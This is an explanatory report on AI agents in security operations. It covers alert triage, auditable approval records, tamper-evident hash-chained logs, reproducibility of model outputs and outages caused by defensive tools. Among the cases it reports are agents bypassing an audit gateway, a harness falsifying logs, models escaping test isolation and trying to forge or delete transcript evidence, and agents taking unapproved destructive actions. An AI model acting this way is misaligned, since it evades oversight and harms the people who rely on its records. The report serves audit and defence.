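*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* compared four styles of presenting an AI recommendation. The 24 participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant classified 16 simulated alerts, four in each style, as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives. One style combined a confidence bar with a written rationale that participants could open.

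| | Confidence bar | Rationale | Counterfactual | Bar and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |

Rationales were the quickest to use, but novices trusted them too readily, and several professionals hesitated to trust unstructured prose. Counterfactuals took more effort but led to better decisions than rationales alone. The difference between counterfactuals and the combined style was not statistically significant.

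The study had no group without explanations, and it does not report how often the AI's recommendations were right. As in Nguyen and colleagues' drone experiment, the higher scores may therefore partly reflect more agreement with the tool. The author works for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, and describes the design advice as preliminary.

A confidence score can also mislead readers who don't know how to act on it. As with isolating the payroll server, the right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary escalation, and p is the chance that the alert is real, escalating is worthwhile when 10p ≥ 1 − p. The threshold is therefore 1/11, or about 9%. An analyst might find a score of 30% reassuring, even though it is more than three times the threshold. The calculation also requires calibrated scores, meaning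 that about 30% of the alerts scored at 30% are real attacks.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, applied this rule to a benchmark of network traffic. They assumed that analysts who see raw confidence scores escalate only alerts scored above 70%. With one of their detectors, that policy missed 27,509 attacks and raised 7,681 false alarms. Calibrating the scores and lowering the threshold to 9% cut the misses to 77 and increased the false alarms to 18,007.

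No people took part, so the results are evidence about thresholds and calibration but not about how analysts read a display. The proposed display also flags scores between 45% and 55% as highly uncertain and escalates them as a precaution. This rule could not have affected the results, because those scores were already far above the threshold.

### Whether checkable claims are enough

Banstola and colleagues conclude that verifiability, meaning how easily an analyst can confirm a claim without redoing the work, is the key to adoption. There is a good argument for the stronger claim that verifiability matters more to a working analyst than faithfulness does. The analyst needs to know whether someone stole the clerk's password, and any evidence of that would be in the logs rather than in the model's inner workings. If the logs show a theft, the analyst can act on them even if the agent actually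 based its conclusion on the severity label. Engineers have more use for faithfulness, because they need to know what the agent will do when the label is wrong.

The main objection is that a checkable report can still omit the record that matters. Suppose the agent closes the payroll alert as benign, citing a travel booking to the right country, a pay run due in the morning and a policy that lets the clerk read the files. All three citations are accurate, but the report omits that someone registered a new phone to receive the account's security codes ten minutes before the sign-in. A reviewer can check each citation in seconds but might have to repeat the investigation to find the missing record.

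*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) studied summaries of 50 real incidents with 18 analysts. According to Banstola and colleagues' account of the results, summaries that the model wrote alone often omitted critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the work took less effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent. An analyst who already knows an incident can spot what is missing from a summary much more easily than someone seeing the alert for the first time.

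*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent designs on 74 types of attack in simulated companies. The simulator also generated innocent activity that looked suspicious, such as sign-ins by travelling employees. On average, the agents' reports missed 12% to 18% of the attack's indicators, and 28% to 39% of the indicators they listed were unrelated to it. Checking citations may not catch these unrelated indicators, because the records of innocent activity are also real.

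An agent is particularly likely to mislead when its searches return nothing. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five agent designs the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. Each design had to search the logs and then close or escalate each alert, and each missed at least 40.4% of the attacks. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record.

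An agent's report of "No matching events found" is easy to verify, but it may mean only that the agent searched in the wrong place. In 1,148 investigations across the five designs, the agent found no records and closed the alert, and 211 of these (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of all alerts, so closing an alert after an empty search was no safer than closing one at random. All five designs ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and newer models may search better.

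In the university study, the agent called 38 alerts benign, and the analysts closed all 38 as benign. They may well have been right, but an omission would be hardest to notice in these tickets, since nobody was likely to look at them again.

In Tsegai and colleagues' tests, asking the agent to check its own work introduced more errors than it fixed. Self-review corrected 16 decisions and made 79 correct ones wrong in one design, and corrected 25 and made 132 wrong in another. The team then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it after seeing the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides or orders more searches. The system closes an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is benign or the investigation is complete enough. On the same alerts, this system missed 3.1% of the attacks and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts,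 compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the earlier designs.

The improvement may not carry over to other SOCs. The alerts came from a single four-day scenario, and the team designed the new system after studying failures on those same alerts. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no benign ones, so a one-line filter that escalated every alert from them would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. The design still addresses the right problem, because it makes the agent justify closing an alert by what it searched as well as what it cited.

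## What makes a security tool auditable

A security tool is auditable if its records let someone who was not there establish what it did and whether it followed a stated policy. Citations and screenshots help the analyst decide at 02:16 whether to lock the payroll account, but the head of security who asks about the lockout the next morning has only the records.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and who was responsible if it didn't. Auditability is the property of the system that makes this possible, and auditing is reconstructing events from the evidence. Auditability doesn't guarantee accountability, because an organisation can have proof that a lockout broke its policy and still decline to say who was responsible. But without auditability,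 nobody could establish that the lockout broke policy.

A tool can be auditable without anyone understanding it. Suppose a neural network scores the payroll activity at 0.90, and company policy allows a lockout only above 0.80 and with an analyst's approval. Even if nobody can explain why the network produced 0.90, a reviewer can confirm from the records that the score was above 0.80, that the on-call analyst approved the lockout, and that the tool locked the right account. Conversely, a detector with faithful SHAP values for every alert is explained but not auditable if nobody records who approved the lockouts.

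A security tool needs logs to be auditable, but logs alone may not be enough. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records an agent's call to a database but not what it asked for or what came back. Logs can also omit context. If an agent tries to isolate the payroll server, is refused, and then isolates a laptop, a log of successful commands would include only the laptop, and the agent's choice would look like a clean decision. Nian and colleagues also prove that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant records contain, nobody can decide from those records whether the tool complied. For example, logs with no field for the approver can't establish whether the right person approved an action, however many entries they contain.

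### Turning a promise into an auditable claim

An organisation might tell its staff that "a person approves every account lockout". Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argue that nobody can check a sentence like this until it names what would settle it. They call a claim auditable when it specifies four things:

1. the policy and its version;
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers;
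3. the records needed, which must be obtainable, and who writes each one;
4. the rule for reaching a verdict from those records.

The organisation has to fix all four before anyone reaches a verdict. Zhao and colleagues adapted this from an international standard for assurance engagements, in which a professional checks a statement about something other than past financial accounts. Before accepting the work, the professional considers whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. The sentence about lockouts specifies none of the four. Here is one way to rewrite it:

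| Element | Auditable version |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Lockout policy, version 3. Before the agent disables an employee's account, a signed-in analyst must approve an authorisation that names the account and the action. The authorisation server issues it. An authorisation that the agent obtains on its own behalf does not count. |
| Actions and period | Every employee account that the agent disabled from 1 to 31 October 2026 |
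| Records and writers | Agent log (the agent); authorisation log (the authorisation server, which another team runs); account log (the identity system, which carries out every lockout) |
| Decision rule | Match each lockout in the account log with an earlier authorisation for the same account and action |

The new version is narrower than the promise. It doesn't cover sessions the agent ended without disabling the account, and it would let an analyst approve a list of named accounts all at once. Employees who heard the original sentence may have assumed something stricter.

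An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on the claim that every lockout in a period followed the policy. The claim is contradicted if the records prove that at least one lockout broke the policy, even if many other records are lost. It is supported if the records prove that they cover every lockout in the period and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

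### Working through October's lockouts

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that sends emails, and the same reasoning works for lockouts.

The authorisation log shows that the on-call analyst approved the payroll account's lockout at 02:15:40. The agent log shows the command at 02:16:02, with a reference to that approval. The account log shows that the identity system disabled the account a second later. These three separately written records agree, so this lockout complied, but the claim about October remains unverified until someone has matched the records for all the other lockouts.

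A week later the agent locks a sales manager's account. Its log contains a confirmation, because someone signed in as the on-call analyst clicked "yes" in the agent's chat window. The account log confirms the lockout, but the authorisation log is complete for that day and contains no authorisation for it, which contradicts the October claim. The analyst may well have meant to approve the lockout, but the policy requires an authorisation, and the only evidence of the click comes from the software the policy is supposed to control. A draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, contains a similar rule (IETF, 2026). A confirmation in the agent's own interface is not authorisation by itself, and the agent must tie it to an authorisation issued by the authorisation server.

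In a third case, the agent log cites no authorisation for the lockout, and the authorisation server lost its log for that hour during a storage migration. This lockout is undecidable because an authorisation may have existed. Reporting a violation would therefore be a mistake, but the auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure.

Finally, the agent's log for the month has a valid signature and lists 40 lockouts, but the account log lists 41 under the agent's credentials. The agent may have acted without logging it, its log may have dropped an entry, or an engineer may have used the same credentials. If no authorisation matches the extra lockout, its status can't be determined until another record shows who sent the command. A screenshot showing "require approval" switched on would not help in any of these cases, because a setting doesn't record lockouts.

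Even with every record, an auditor can't tell what the analyst understood when approving. Zhao and colleagues also made up their records for teaching and did not test whether real auditors reach the right verdicts this way.

### Three conditions for supporting a claim

Most of the difficulty is in reaching "supported", and Zhao and colleagues identify three conditions for it.

The first requirement is that a record the agent doesn't write covers its actions. Auditors do something similar with company accounts when they start from an outside party's confirmation and look for the matching entry in the books. For lockouts, the account log can be that record, because the identity system carries out the command. But this works only if the agent has no other way to lock someone out. If it could shut an employee out by changing a firewall rule, the account log would show nothing. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala,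 2026) describes a similar gap with a gateway, a separate program that checks and logs an agent's commands before they run. In tests with two agent products that still had their built-in tools switched on, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway, so the gateway had nothing to log.

The second condition is that each authorisation specifies the exact action and target. Suppose the analyst approves disabling the clerk's account, but the agent mixes up similar usernames and disables the payroll director's. A record that contains only "approved: yes" would not show which account the analyst had approved disabling. Zhao and colleagues point out that the IETF draft's minimum list of audit fields has this weakness because it includes the requested action but not details such as its target. An approval also needs a limit on reuse. Shah and Kathrotia (2026),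 in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, recommend logging each approval's identifier and how many times the agent has acted on it.

The third condition is completeness, which means that every relevant event has an entry in the log. Integrity means only that nobody has changed the entries since they were written, so the log of 40 lockouts may have integrity and still be incomplete if the agent carried out 41.

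### Why a signature cannot reveal a missing entry

Organisations often present signed logs as full audit trails. Zhao and colleagues prove that signatures cannot establish completeness, and the proof is short. Imagine two versions of October:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised lockouts | A, B | A, B |
| Unauthorised lockouts | None | C |
| Entries in the agent's log | A, B | A, B |
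| Signature on the log | Valid | Valid |
| The claim | True | False |

Anyone who reads only the agent's log sees the same entries in both versions and must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". A stronger signature wouldn't help, because the software computes it from the entries that exist. Giving an outside party a copy of the signed log wouldn't help either, because the copies would be identical. A reader can tell the versions apart by checking the account log, which contains C only in the second version.

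The same argument applies to authorisation. If only the agent records approvals, the auditor can't rule out that the agent wrote October's confirmations without anyone's approval.

The proof assumes that the agent may leave actions out of its log but never invents them, and that the independent systems record accurately. The first assumption does not weaken the result, since an agent that could also invent entries would only be harder to audit. The second matters more in practice, because an auditor who compares the agent's log with the identity team's logs may reach the wrong verdict if the identity team's logs are unreliable.

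### Building a tamper-evident log

Integrity is still worth having, and a hash chain is the usual way to protect it. A hash function turns any data into a short, fixed-length value. The same data always give the same value, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find different data that give it too. In a hash chain, each entry stores

h(i) = H(h(i−1), i, entry(i)),

where H is the hash function, i is the entry's position and h(i−1) is the hash stored with the previous entry. Each hash therefore depends on everything before it.

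A toy hash function shows how this works. It adds the previous hash, the position and the number of letters in the entry, multiplies the sum by 43, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

| i | Entry | Letters | Calculation | h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alert raised | 11 | 43 × (0 + 1 + 11) = 516 | 516 |
| 2 | lockout denied | 13 | 43 × (516 + 2 + 13) = 22,833 | 833 |
| 3 | account locked out | 16 | 43 × (833 + 3 + 16) = 36,636 | 636 |

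These entries are embarrassing for the tool's operator, because the account was locked after an analyst refused the lockout. Suppose the operator changes the second entry to "lockout approved", which has 15 letters. Its hash should now be 919, but the log still has 833, so a check catches the change. If the operator also replaces 833 with 919, the check fails at the third entry, whose hash should then be 334 but is still 636.

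But the hash function is public, so the same person can also replace the third hash. The log then reads 516, 919, 334 and passes every check. Only someone who kept the original value of 636 could tell that the log had changed, so a party outside the tamperer's control has to hold the latest hash. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a log of this kind, lists this attack as one that the chain cannot expose on its own.

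Now suppose the recorder never writes the second entry. "Account locked out" becomes entry 2, with a hash of 43 × (516 + 2 + 16) = 22,962, or 962. The chain is valid, and its latest hash matches the 962 that the outside party received.

| What happens | Chain alone | Latest hash held outside |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters an entry and leaves the hashes alone | Caught | Caught |
| Someone alters an entry and recalculates the later hashes | Missed | Caught |
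| Someone deletes the last entry | Missed | Caught |
| The recorder never writes the entry | Missed | Missed |

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a hash chain on a synthetic log of 10,000 events. They edited or deleted an entry at ten positions, and the chain exposed every change except the one to the final entry. It also failed to expose any case in which the operator kept two diverging versions of the log for different readers, since each version was valid by itself. Publishing the hashes externally exposed all of these cases. This protects only entries written before the latest hash was published, and an attacker who takes over the machine can write whatever they like from then on.

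The position numbers in the chain don't reveal an event the recorder skipped, because the recorder gives that event's number to the next one. Numbering helps when something other than the recorder does it. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent witness programs at the points an agent must pass through to act, each numbering the events at its point. A missing entry would leave a visible gap in that witness's sequence, but only for actions that pass a witness.

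### A chain that verified on 28 false logs

An agent's log usually comes from its harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls and passes messages back and forth. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash-chained log to the harness of a coding agent called aider, then made the harness falsify it. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain still passed verification in all 28 runs. They also kept a second log outside the harness, and comparing the two exposed every falsification, because omitted text appeared only in the outside log and fabricated text only in the harness's log.

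The chain was bound to fail because the harness computed the hashes over whatever it had written. Testing the comparison on unseen logs is more informative. Dai and colleagues fixed their rules in advance, ran three harnesses with a different company's model, and caught 64 of 66 alterations. The check for fabricated and rewritten text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

In an earlier round, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exemptions chosen beforehand it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause, and exemptions written partly after the results were known reduced them to one. A SOC that adopted this method should expect to spend time adjusting its exemptions too.

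Careful reading is a poor substitute for a second log when checking whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues asked three language models to spot altered logs. The model that best distinguished them from originals detected about half. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the unaltered ones. Human readers, by majority vote, detected 37% of the altered logs.

Logs can also be incomplete even when no one has been dishonest. When the model sent several tool calls at once, the unmodified SWE-agent harness rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. Its logs lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, for this or a similar reason. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

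It also matters where the second log is recorded. In one test, the harness changed a failing result to a passing one before the model or the log received it, so a log of the model's messages contained the same false result. A record of how the test program had actually ended revealed the change in all 11 runs with a failing result to hide. A SOC reviewer therefore needs the identity system's own record of the lockout as well as an outside copy of the agent's conversation.

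These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not apply to security work, but the basic weakness of a self-written log does. Agents may also interfere with records. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped the isolation of an internal cybersecurity test. The investigators documented agents' attempts to forge, edit or delete transcript evidence.

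### Where to keep the latest hash

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several places to put the latest hash, a step known as anchoring.

| Option | What a reader has to trust | What the parties must agree on first |
|---|---|---|
| No outside anchor | The operator | Nothing |
| Signed digest given to another party | The signing key | Whose key counts |
| Timestamp authority | The authority | Which authority |
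| Transparency log (a public, append-only list) | The log's operator | Which log |
| Public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running | Nothing |

For internal reviews, a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite may be enough. Where two organisations have already agreed on an auditor, a timestamp authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. A blockchain is worthwhile when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral third party.

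Anchoring a log on a blockchain need not cost much. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish only one hash for each batch of 100 events. At the fees they assume, anchoring 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Larger batches are cheaper but leave recent entries unprotected for longer. At one event per second, a batch of 100 takes 100 seconds to fill. The researchers did not build the other options for comparison, so the advantage of a blockchain is based on their analysis of trust rather than on measurements.

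The simpler options should be enough for most SOCs. A dispute over the payroll lockout would probably involve the employee, the company and perhaps a regulator. A hash of the log deposited with the company's outside auditor would show whether anyone had rewritten it. The case for a blockchain is stronger when a security contractor's agent locks out a customer's staff, although the two companies could instead name a timestamp authority in their contract.

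As Brömme explains, an anchor shows that a record existed in a particular form by a particular time. None of these options proves that a log is true, because a compromised recorder could suppress the real event and anchor a harmless substitute. If the organisation loses the record, the hash can't restore it. Publishing only hashes keeps sensitive content off the outside system, which also matters when the organisation later has to erase personal data.

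### What a reviewer needs to reconstruct one decision

To reconstruct the payroll lockout, a reviewer needs more than the command and the time.

| Part of the record | For the payroll lockout | Best outside source |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The alert and every log record the agent retrieved, with a hash of each | SIEM and file server |
| Model and prompt version | The exact model, its standing instructions and the definitions of its tools | Deployment system |
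| Policy version | Lockout policy, version 3, and the result of each check | The system that applies the policy |
| Tool calls | Every query and command with its full details, including failures and refusals | Gateway |
| Authorisation | Who approved which action on which account, when, and what the approval screen showed | Authorisation server |
| Effect | The account disabled at 02:16:03, and any errors | Identity system |

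This list draws on the record format of Bindschaedler and colleagues, which keeps the model's proposed action separate from the command that ran. This separation would expose the mix-up between the clerk and the payroll director. Every record also needs a shared identifier so that a reviewer can match entries from different systems. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user, the agent and the outside service each write their own records and link them in this way.

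Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning text. They argue that it varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and that the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. An auditor doesn't need it to check whether a person approved the lockout. Engineers investigating why the agent requested the lockout would find it useful, so a SOC could reasonably keep it separately, with tighter access.

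The format of the record affects how quickly people can use it. In one simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log for the policy check on a destructive command. The search returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, while a search on a dedicated field returned only the correct entry.

The software should also write each part of the record when the event happens. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes compliance guidance that warns against reconstructing the record after a workflow has finished. Existing logs often lack the details needed to do so. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed agents' logs through a policy monitor and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Recording events immediately need not slow the tool much. Nian and colleagues report that a program which checked each tool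 call and wrote a signed, hash-chained record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes seconds to respond.

### Why rerunning the model may not reproduce the decision

Saving the inputs and rerunning the model may not reproduce a decision that someone questions, because the same inputs can produce a different output. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) according to a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory the output never varies.

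A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave an open model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

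The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which it adds numbers, which can slightly change the rounded result. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the amount of other traffic on the server can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. When an agent is rerun, the changed token might be part of a log query, and the rerun would then work from different evidence.

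The researchers fixed this by making the order of addition independent of the group size, after which all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, their version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) therefore treats exact reproduction as a solvable engineering problem. But *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that it works only with the same hardware and software versions, and a SOC that rents its model from a provider usually controls neither. Some current models also don't let customers set the temperature, according to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026). It recommends recording the model's output at the time and measuring how often a replay matches it.

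Rerunning the payroll case doesn't show whether the original log is true, whether the agent closes the alert this time or locks the account again. Reruns are more useful for finding out what an agent tends to do, as in the earlier test of deleting the ticket's severity label. Engineers who try this should first rerun the unchanged case many times to see how much the results ordinarily vary, because a difference no larger than that variation is not evidence that the label had an effect.

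## When a defensive action causes the damage

An auditor may find that the payroll tool followed every line of its policy, even though its response delayed two thousand people's wages. The defence itself caused this safety violation, whereas the attacker does the damage when a tool misses an attack.

A defence can do harm in three ways. The tool may act on a false alarm, for example by disabling the account of a clerk who is travelling. It may respond too broadly to a real attack, for example by isolating the whole payroll server when the attacker has only one stolen password. Or the tool itself may fail, as when a faulty update to the endpoint software crashes the server. A better detector would help only with the first problem, because in the second the tool correctly identified an attack and in the third there was no alert to assess.

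### Reversibility and scope

Reversibility is how completely and quickly someone can restore what an action changed. Scope of effect is how many people, machines and services the action disrupts, including those that depend on what it changed. The table ranks the four payroll responses from least to most disruptive.

| Response | Scope of effect | How to undo it | What undoing it cannot restore |
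|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | Nothing to undo | Secrecy of any files a thief copies |
| End the session | One user, briefly | The user signs in again | Unsaved work |
| Disable the account | One user, on every system | An administrator re-enables the account | Deadlines the user missed |
| Isolate the server | The payroll department and everyone it pays | An administrator reconnects the server and restarts interrupted jobs | A pay run that missed the bank's deadline |

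Ranking the actions by scope or by reversibility gives the same order, but circumstances can change it. If only the clerk can approve the pay run, disabling the clerk's account does as much damage as isolating the server.

Products often describe a response as reversible because a single command undoes it. Suppose the tool isolates the server at 02:16, the pay run takes an hour, and the bank needs the file by 06:00. An administrator who reconnects the server at 04:30 undoes the mistake completely. At 05:30 the same command takes the same few seconds, but everyone's wages are late. An action is reversible in practice only if

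time to notice + time to decide + time to repair < time until the first lasting harm.

Here the right-hand side is 2 hours and 44 minutes, which is plenty of time if an analyst is watching the queue but far too little if nobody looks at it until eight. Doing nothing also causes permanent harm once a thief has the salary files, because nobody can take them back. Which risk to accept depends on how likely each harm is and how long a person would take to decide.

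### Automatic action on a false alarm

Faulty rules and updates caused the best-documented outages from defensive software. None resulted from an AI agent's decision, although some of the same conditions would apply to an agent.

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a detection update that mistook svchost.exe, a core Windows file, for a virus. The software quarantined the file on computers running one version of Windows XP. According to The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010), the affected machines kept restarting and lost network access, which complicated the clean-up. McAfee withdrew the update and issued a clean one. Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* describes how to repair a machine by installing a file that suppressed the false detection and then restoring svchost.exe from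 quarantine.

McAfee said the faulty update affected 0.5% of its corporate customers, according to eWEEK's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*. But those affected included police forces and hospitals. In *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines*, Prince (2010) cites reports that several emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without traumatic injuries.

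An agent could cause the same harm if it wrongly judged an essential file to be malicious and had permission to quarantine it. It might do so less often, because it could look up what svchost.exe does before acting. The McAfee case is not evidence on that point, but it shows that one wrong verdict is enough to cause the harm when the target is essential and the action is automatic.

The Microsoft Defender error of 13 January 2023 was milder but harder to reverse. A Defender rule was supposed to stop macros, small programs inside Office documents, from calling certain Windows functions. *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023) explains that an update gave the rule incorrect detection logic, and Defender deleted files that matched it. Most were shortcuts, the icons people click to open programs. Customers lost files only if they had set the rule to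 block, not to audit mode, which logs a match without acting on it.

Microsoft corrected the rule, but the corrected update did not restore the deleted shortcuts, so customers had to follow separate instructions to recreate them. Similarly, correcting an agent that wrongly deletes things would prevent further mistakes, but restoring what it had already deleted would require a saved copy.

Defender made a similar error in 2026, but this time the repair was easier. An update on 30 April classified two root certificates from the company DigiCert as malware. Windows uses root certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust. *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert root certificates as malware* reports that Defender quarantined them automatically, which put those checks at risk. Writing for DigiCert in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*,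 Hanspal (2026) says the corrected update should restore the certificates automatically.

A quarantine that deletes nothing can still do lasting harm if release is slow, because an invoice held for a week may arrive after its deadline. In February 2026, a new rule for spotting malicious links caused Microsoft's Exchange Online to hold back legitimate email. Microsoft's incident notice, *EX1227432*, dates the problem from 5 to 12 February. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reports that a separate fault in the process for unblocking messages added to the delay. The same article mentions an incident in May 2025 in which a machine-learning model marked messages from Gmail as spam. This is closer to an AI tool causing disruption than the rule-based cases are, because a statistical detector's verdicts moved people's email, but the model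 was not an agent.

### Failure of the tool itself

The largest of these outages happened without the software classifying anything as an attack. CrowdStrike's Falcon endpoint software runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. This lets it detect and block malicious programs early, but also means a crash in Falcon can take down the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of detection rule that was defined with 21 inputs, although the software supplied only 20. Tests missed the error because they used a wildcard for the last input. A wildcard accepts any value, so the software never tried to read the missing input. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a specific value for the 21st input. The software read past the end of its input list, and Windows crashed.

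Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file, but many machines could not stay running long enough to receive a fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used internet scans to look for the outage's effects on US hospitals. They detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with data (34%). Of the 1,098 services that went down, they classed 239 as patient-facing, including health records, medical imaging and fetal monitoring. Among the outages they timed by scanning hospital addresses, 58% ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than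 48 hours. The scans could not show whether hospitals had workarounds. The study did not measure injuries to patients, but a doctor who cannot open a medical image for six hours may have to treat the patient without it.

The outage shows what can happen when software has deep access to millions of machines and changes on all of them at once. An agent that relies on such software is exposed to the same risk, even if the agent itself has read-only access. Requiring a person to approve each response would not have prevented the outage, because Falcon was not responding to anything. CrowdStrike writes that the faulty content was separate from Falcon's AI detection, so the outage is not evidence about how well AI makes decisions.

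Releasing the update in stages would have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of the 8.5 million affected machines first and then paused, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since added staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive updates. With staged releases, however, the machines updated last wait longer for protection against new attacks.

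The internet company Cloudflare (2025) cites that need for speed in its account of an outage on 18 November 2025. Its bot detector, a machine-learning model, scores each web request to estimate whether it comes from a program or a person. Because attackers change tactics quickly, Cloudflare refreshes the list of features the model uses every few minutes across its whole network. A database change filled that list with duplicates and pushed it past the limit of 200 features. On Cloudflare's newer system, the software crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older system kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots would also have blocked many real visitors. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

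Cloudflare later changed its products to fall back on the last configuration that worked. Where that is impossible, engineers choose in advance whether a product should fail open, letting traffic through with reduced protection, or fail closed, blocking it. Neither option is always safe. If the program that checks payroll sign-ins breaks, it could let a thief in by failing open or lock out a clerk by failing closed.

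### Agents and over-broad responses

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI security agent causing an outage through its own response action. This is weak evidence that such agents are safe, because few organisations let them act alone, and a company that locks out an employee by mistake has little reason to announce it.

Over-broad responses are also poorly documented, and the nearest public case is disputed. In December 2025, the security company Koi Security published a report on a Chinese hacking operation that named a domain belonging to MeetingTV, a videoconferencing startup. Security companies use such reports to decide what to block. Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* (2026) reports that Koi removed the domain in February after finding no evidence of a connection, but that MeetingTV says many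 products continued to block it. MeetingTV's chief executive said there were hundreds of blocklists and no way to know which businesses used which.

MeetingTV alleges that AI invented the link, but its court filings contain no direct evidence of this, and Koi argues that vendors may have had other reasons for the blocks. Whatever the cause, Koi could correct its own report but had no control over the copies. A SOC whose agent shares suspicious domains with other organisations could likewise be unable to reverse an action once it has spread.

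Agents outside security have caused more clearly documented trouble. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) describes a 13-hour disruption to an Amazon cloud service after actions by a coding agent called Kiro. Amazon attributed the disruption to user error. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) discusses news reports that an assistant booking gym classes for its user removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. A security agent that can disable accounts could also take an unapproved shortcut.

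A bad fixed rule makes the same mistake on every machine, so people notice quickly and one correction stops it. An AI agent may make a different mistake each time, which would limit the damage from any one error but make the errors harder to spot and reproduce. The damage would be less contained if thousands of organisations used the same model and its provider released a faulty version.

People can also cause outages by rushing to defend a system. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare had an outage while its engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in widely used web software. According to TechInformed, the outage lasted 25 minutes and affected about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

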